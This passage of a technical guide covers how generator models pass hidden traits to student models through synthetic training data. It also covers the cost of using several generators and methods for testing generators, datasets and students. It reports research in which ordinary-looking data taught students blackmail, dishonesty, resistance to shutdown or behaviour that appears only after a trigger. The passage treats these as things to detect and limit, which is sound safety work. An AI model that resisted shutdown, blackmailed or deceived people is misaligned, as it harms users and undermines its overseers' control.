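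Developers can lose access to a generator altogether. Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 for a time and later restored it. OpenAI has closed its fine-tuning service to new users, so they can no longer fine-tune a GPT model there for a committee. The host whose prices Banerjee and colleagues used has since dropped those models from its price list. Such interruptions happen more often with a committee than with a single generator, but each does less harm because the other generators remain available.

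A split committee is also preferable when prompts are confidential, because each of its four members receives only a quarter of the prompts, while every member of a selecting or merging committee receives all of them. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days by default, and a developer would have to check how long each of the other providers keeps it.

### A second generator for part of the data

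A developer can get some of the benefit of a committee by using a second generator only where it matters. Suppose one model answers all N prompts and another then replaces M of the answers. If c₁ and c₂ are their costs per answer and S is the cost of finding the prompts, then

C = N × c₁ + M × c₂ + S + J + F

In the open replication, rewriting 4.2% of the answers removed about four fifths of the increase in blackmail. If Fable 5.2 has answered a million reasoning problems, replacing the same share, 42,000 answers, with GPT-6.2 Astra's costs $16,968. Having Gemini 4 Hydrogen sort all million prompts by type, with a 10-token label for each, adds about $825. Together, these steps raise the cost of the dataset by 4.4%. If the developer picks the 42,000 prompts before generating the dataset, Fable 5.2 doesn't have to answer them, and the only extra cost is the sorting.

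The developer may have to guess several times which prompts matter, and each guess requires training and testing another student. But having all four models answer every problem costs $757,500 more than using Fable 5.2 alone. That difference would pay for about 42 rounds of sorting and rewriting, not counting the cost of the students. A partial committee is therefore much better value for a trait the developer has already found. However, the blackmail result came from ordinary assistant data, so the share that needs rewriting in a set of reasoning problems could be quite different.

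The developer can guard against traits that nobody has found yet by giving a second generator a random share of all the prompts. Splitting the prompts evenly between Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon would cost $303,000. Each generator added after that seems to help less, at least for quality.

*Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) compared training data from one to five generators, keeping the total number of examples the same. The student, a small Qwen model, went through fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. On the main test, which required combining skills in unfamiliar ways, every mixture beat the single generator. Five generators also beat one in all eight comparisons on other benchmarks, but two did better on average than five. The student solved 30.4% of problems on the first attempt with two generators and 21.5% with five. With 64 attempts, the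 figures were 59.0% and 55.3%.

*Beyond the Best Teacher* (2026) found that going from two generators to four raised the student's average score only from 16.10 to 16.70. The generators trained one after another, with later ones concentrating on problems that earlier ones couldn't solve. Neither experiment measured inherited traits, and each generator supplies a smaller share of the data in a group of four than in a group of two. But a developer who can afford to properly test only two generators loses little quality by stopping there.

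### When a committee is too expensive

Cloud's objection holds when several frontier models must each write long answers to every prompt, especially if another model must also judge or merge them. It also holds for step-by-step merging, and for a pool of 20 expensive generators with no router. In these cases the extra money could buy much more data from one model. For example, the selecting committee costs an extra $757,500, which would pay for almost 1.9 million more answers from Fable 5.2.

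However, more data from one generator isn't an equal substitute for a committee. In the fixed-budget study, the benefit levelled off within a few hundred dollars, and larger sets from one generator can strengthen subliminal learning. A developer should compare the committee with other improvements the same money could buy, such as a better judge or more tests.

The cost objection fails when prompts are split among models with similar prices, however long the answers are, and it fails for short answers in nearly every design. If the gardening company had all four frontier models answer its 50,000 prompts, the answers would cost $1,840, compared with $640 for Fable 5.2 alone. Splitting the prompts randomly among the four would cost $460. For a dataset of that size, checking four contracts and testing four models would probably cost the company more than the answers.

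## Testing the generators, the data and the trained model

A developer can look for inherited traits in the candidate generators, in the dataset, during training and in the finished student. The early checks take little effort and can keep the developer from wasting resources on a bad dataset. Only testing the finished student measures what it has picked up, so that test is still needed when the earlier results are good.

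### Measuring each candidate

Testing starts with a written list of traits. Each trait needs test prompts, a rule for scoring the answers and a rate at which the developer would reject the generator. It's best to set that rate before seeing any scores, because a mediocre score looks more acceptable once the generator turns out to be cheap. The gardening company's list might include brand recommendations, flattery, invented plant diseases and advice to use banned pesticides.

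Every candidate should answer the same prompts. Anthropic (2026) did this for misconduct by AI agents, running one set of simulated scenarios on models from six developers. Candidates can differ widely. According to *Gemma Needs Help* (2026), over 70% of eight-turn conversations with the 27-billion-weight Gemma contained strong negative emotion, compared with under 1% for models outside the Gemma and Gemini families. Gemma's average frustration score rose from 1.5 to 5.5 as the pressure continued, so a test that stopped after one reply would have missed most of the increase. A second judge model rescored 260 of the replies, and 78% of its scores fell within one point of the first judge's. A developer should run a check like this for every trait, because if the judge scores a trait wrongly, all later comparisons of that trait will be unreliable.

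Test results apply only to the exact version tested, so a record that lists the model only as "Gemini" is almost useless. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) scored Gemini models on how much they flattered users who wanted praise for their intelligence. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 4.15, which the study classes as severe, while Gemini 3.0 Flash scored 2.64.

### Keeping a provenance record

For each answer, the developer should store the generator's full version name, the provider, the date, the system prompt and the sampling settings. The developer should also record each generator's known ancestry in a separate entry, which also helps in choosing committee members. Providers sometimes change the model behind a name, so it makes sense to repeat a few dozen fixed test prompts every day while generation runs.

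The system prompt can give the generator a trait by itself, as it did in most experiments on subliminal learning. So if the gardening company instructs its generator to sound enthusiastic about products, it has to test the generator with that instruction in place.

The record should also cover any model that judges answers. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that some traits can reach a student through a judge's scores alone, even when the judge only ranks the student's own attempts. The traits stopped passing when the researchers removed the difference in reward between judges with and without the trait. The effect was inconsistent, and the researchers didn't detect it when they built a judge with the same preference on another model. This is some reason to choose a judge from outside the student's family.

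### Reading the data

Reading a sample of the data catches brand names and obvious misconduct, but is a weak test for anything subtler. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, 2026) used automated search to build 6,575 small datasets that look ordinary but change a student's behaviour in unexpected ways, such as making it resist shutdown. They showed machine-learning researchers 64 datasets and asked which behaviour each would cause. The researchers were right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and a frontier model was right 86% of the time.

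The search favoured datasets that judges would misread, so the effects of ordinary data may be easier to predict. But Ye and colleagues cite a real case in which Anthropic found, after releasing Claude Opus 4.7, that data meant to teach the model business skills had made it more dishonest. A developer can have a frontier model read samples of the data and list the side effects it expects, then add these to the list of traits to test. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) proposes predicting the effects from the model's internals as well. The method averages the activations that the dataset produces in the base model, then adds that average to the model's activations while it answers test questions.

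### Putting a hidden effect into words

Text optimisation searches for a system prompt that would make an untrained model write the dataset. If the search returns "You love cats", the data probably carries a preference for cats, even if it consists entirely of numbers.

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* explains why this should work when a system prompt gave the generator its trait. Let s* be that prompt and s any other. The average training loss under s is

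L(s) = H + KL(P(· | s*) ‖ P(· | s))

H measures the randomness of the generator's own answers and doesn't depend on s. The Kullback–Leibler term is zero when s = s* and positive when s produces different answers. Given enough unfiltered data from the same model, the original prompt therefore predicts that data best.

Nobody can try every possible prompt, so the method, called SALVE, starts with a soft prompt, which is 128 lists of numbers that stand in for the words of a system prompt. It adjusts these numbers to predict the data while the model's weights stay fixed. It then prompts the model to repeat its system prompt, which often produces a readable description of what the numbers encode. The model sometimes answers "You are a helpful assistant" instead, so SALVE builds the description one sentence at a time. In each of 12 rounds, it samples 64 possible continuations and keeps the four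 prompts that best predict 256 of the training examples.

The researchers ran SALVE 20 times on number sequences from Qwen generators given a system prompt to love an animal. SALVE named the animal in 18 runs. An earlier method that also turns a soft prompt into words named it in 17, and seven other search methods never did. One SALVE run took about 1.5 GPU-hours, or $3 at $2 per GPU-hour.

SALVE did much worse when the researchers gave the generator its preference with a learned steering vector instead of a prompt. It named the animal in only 22 of 108 runs. In another 36, it found a prompt naming the animal but rejected it for one that fitted the data better. The steering-vector result is probably the better guide for most developers, because there is no system prompt to recover when a commercial generator acquired a trait in training. Reading the rejected prompts as well would catch more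 traits but would also produce more false leads.

A dataset can carry a trait that the student doesn't pick up. SALVE often named the animal in data that barely affected Llama students. But the same kind of data did pass on the preference when the researchers added 16 random tokens to the students' system prompt during both training and testing. A developer should therefore treat a positive result as a warning even if the first student seems unaffected.

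When the researchers diluted the data with neutral numbers, SALVE began to name the animal at about the same level of dilution as students began to prefer it. A committee's data is similarly diluted, so searching each member's answers separately should give a clearer signal, provided each answer is labelled with the member that wrote it. False alarms seem rare, since SALVE almost always returned generic prompts on randomly chosen preference pairs. However, it can invent details (one recovered prompt about flattery also mentioned carbohydrates), and the researchers tested it only on datasets built to contain an effect.

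### Looking for a generator's bias in its words

A cheaper method needs only the text. Jürß and Liò (2026), in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, studied filtered phantom-transfer data from generators told to favour the United Kingdom, New York City, Catholicism, Ronald Reagan or Stalin. They converted each answer into an embedding e and calculated

signature = average of [e(answer) − e(clean answer to the same prompt)]

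The subtraction removes the subject of the prompt, and the averaging reveals a bias too weak to see in one answer. They then checked whether any of the 20 terms closest to the signature related to the favoured subject.

When the clean answers came from the same model without the bias, the list contained a related term for 97% of the biased datasets and wrongly pointed to any given unrelated subject 7% of the time. When the clean answers came from two other models, the figures were 57% and 11%. The second pair of figures is again more realistic for a trait built into the generator, because no clean copy of that generator exists. At an 11% false-alarm rate, a developer who checks five unrelated subjects has a 44% chance of at least one false alarm.

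Much of the difficulty comes from style. For a preference for Britain, the method listed words such as "telly" and "bloke" with GPT-4.1, "Antiques" and "Vintage" with Gemma, and "Enjoy" and "Celebrate" with Qwen. Someone who didn't already suspect a preference for Britain would learn little from Qwen's list. The method also confused Reagan with Stalin and New York with the United Kingdom, and it can't tell praise from criticism. Jürß and Liò tested it only on datasets in which every answer came from the biased generator.

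### Limiting a known trait during training

If the data carries a known trait and the developer has to use it anyway, the training itself can hold the student back. Liu and colleagues built their control on the trait-direction account of subliminal learning. They scored a fixed set of answers under system prompts with and without the trait, which gave them a direction to monitor. Every five training steps they measured how far the student had moved along it, x, and added a penalty if x had left a narrow band from −h to h:

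penalty = 0.05 × [max(0, x − h)² + max(0, −h − x)²]

The penalty is zero inside the band, and training continues as usual. The method that sharply cut a Qwen student's malicious answers could also limit two traits at once, reducing malicious answers from 43% to zero and the preference for owls from 21% to 2%.

The loss of accuracy depended on the model. Qwen students lost at most 0.14 percentage points on the number task, but Llama students lost 3.5 to 4.3 points in the animal-preference experiments. Penalizing any departure from the original model's predictions lowered accuracy by about 12 points for a similar reduction in malicious answers. These figures cover only the number sequences, so the effect on writing, coding or reasoning is unknown.

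One control experiment raises doubts about how the method works. Liu and colleagues shuffled the animal labels before computing the direction, which should have removed the direction's connection to owls. The penalty still lowered the preference for owls from 15.4% to 2.6%, almost as low as the 2.0% reached with the correct direction. A random direction had little effect.

### Comparing the student with a control student

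A control student has the same base model, prompts, number of examples and training settings as the student being tested. The only difference is that its training answers come from a generator that scored low for the trait. The untrained model is a poor substitute, because fine-tuning on almost anything changes a model's behaviour. Blank and colleagues trained a Qwen student on numbers from an OLMo generator with a preference for tigers. The student named tigers in 8.4% of its answers before training and 2.6% afterwards. Without a control student, nobody can tell whether the generator's preference caused that fall or whether training on any number sequences would have done the same.

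This comparison can start straight after fine-tuning, since most of the safety-related behaviour that Google DeepMind measured in Gemini was already present by then.

Suppose the control student recommends the fertiliser in 5% of its replies, and the company wants to know whether the new student does so in 10%. The number of independent test replies it needs from each student is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

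Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. Setting z₁ to 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and setting z₂ to 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The result is

n = 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.09) / 0.0025 ≈ 432

With only 100 replies from each student, the company would detect the difference about 27% of the time. If it tests 20 traits, it should expect one false alarm even if the student has inherited none of them. Using a stricter threshold to account for this raises the number of replies needed from each student to about 820. For a trait that must never appear, such as leaking passwords, seeing no cases in 432 runs is still consistent with a true rate of about 0.7%.

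Answers to different prompts give more information than repeated answers to one prompt, so adding prompts to a test helps more than sampling more answers per prompt. Liu and colleagues' test for malicious behaviour used eight prompts with 20 answers each. If answers to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.1, those 160 answers give as much information as about 55 independent ones (160 / (1 + 19 × 0.1)).

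Results also vary between training runs. Three of Liu and colleagues' Qwen students, trained to pick up a preference for tigers, showed it at an average rate of 16.1%, with a standard deviation of 25.9 points. Rates of 46%, 1% and 1%, for example, would give almost exactly those figures. Anyone who trained only one student could have concluded that the trait transfers strongly or not at all.

The company therefore needs several students of each kind, trained with different random seeds. If the true rate has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points across training runs, the company needs about seven students and seven control students, with 432 replies from each, to tell 5% from 10%. Collecting 10,000 replies from each would only reduce that to six of each kind. Each small student cost $30 in the open replication of Google DeepMind's work, so 14 would cost $420 at that price.

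It also helps to report variation between students separately from the noise in measuring each student, as *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) does. Large variation calls for more training runs, while noisy measurement calls for more test prompts.

### Why the student doesn't match its generator

Testing the generator doesn't establish how often the student will show a behavior. In the Gemini experiments, the generator's and student's scores for date confusion and blackmail didn't match. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* suggests that a given set of prompts may pass on only some of a generator's traits. For example, a student can pick up the generator's tendency to roleplay without whatever restrained the generator.

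How strongly a student picks up its generator's preferences also depends on the kind of data. Liu and colleagues generated several kinds of text with a Qwen model that preferred owls. Students trained on its mathematical solutions named owls in 18.7% of their answers, compared with 3.9% for students trained on tables of made-up symbols, 0.4% for those trained on real code, and 1.1% for the untrained model. A developer who intends to buy code should therefore test a student trained on code.

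The choice of examples also matters. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues replaced 3,000 of a student model's 10,000 examples after each pass through the data. The student's preference for owls ended at 1.7% when they chose the replacements at random, but reached 96.1% when they chose the examples that the student scored, at that point in training, as most typical of an owl-lover. The generator and the amount of data were the same in both cases.

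Sometimes a student learns the subject of its generator's preference but not whether the generator liked or disliked it. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, students trained on numbers from a generator that hated cats named a cat as an animal they loved in 39% of their answers, compared with 42% for students of a cat-loving generator and 8% for the original model.

### Traits that nobody listed

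All these comparisons test only for listed traits, so a student can pass them and still have a trait that nobody thought to include, or one that appears only after a trigger that the prompts don't contain. It may also have acquired a trait similar to a listed one, such as a liking for green instead of emerald. Zhao and Zhong saw broad changes across similar items early in training and more specific ones later. Testing for a few traits similar to each listed one is an easy precaution.

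A developer with access to the student's weights can search for a hidden trait without a list of candidates. The weight lens from *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* measures how strongly the changes from LoRA training point toward the model's internal representation of each of 12,688 English words. The hidden trait ranked first for 24 of 30 students and in the top ten for all of them. For students with the cat trait, the top word was "kitten". The scores also separated students with a trait from neutral controls.

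That result is impressive for favourite animals and colours, which have names. A readiness to cheat or blackmail may not correspond to any single word, and most of the tests used one model whose generators got their traits from system prompts. A judge could also read answers from the student and the control student side by side, without a list, and describe any consistent difference. The developer can then test each description with new prompts.

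### From warning sign to next step

| Warning sign | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| One candidate scores far above the others for a trait | Its training or its system prompt | Retest without the system prompt, then drop the candidate if the score stays high |
| Every candidate scores high | A trait the generators share | Have people write the answers that matter, since mixing these generators won't help |
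| The daily test prompts suddenly give different scores | The provider changed the model | Set aside answers written since the last normal result and test the new version |
| Text optimisation names an odd subject | A lean in one generator's answers, or an invented detail | Repeat the search on each generator's answers, then test a student for that subject |
| Word analysis lists related terms | A bias, or the generator's normal style | Read the answers for praise or criticism and compare them with clean answers |
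| The student and the control student both show the trait | The base model, the prompts or fine-tuning in general | Change the prompts or the base model before paying for new answers |
| Only the student shows the trait | The generator's answers | Swap answers on selected prompts and retrain |
| One training run in several shows the trait | Variation between random seeds | Train more students of both kinds before deciding |
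| The trait appears under one system prompt only | Behaviour tied to the training prompt or a trigger | Retest under every system prompt that customers will use |
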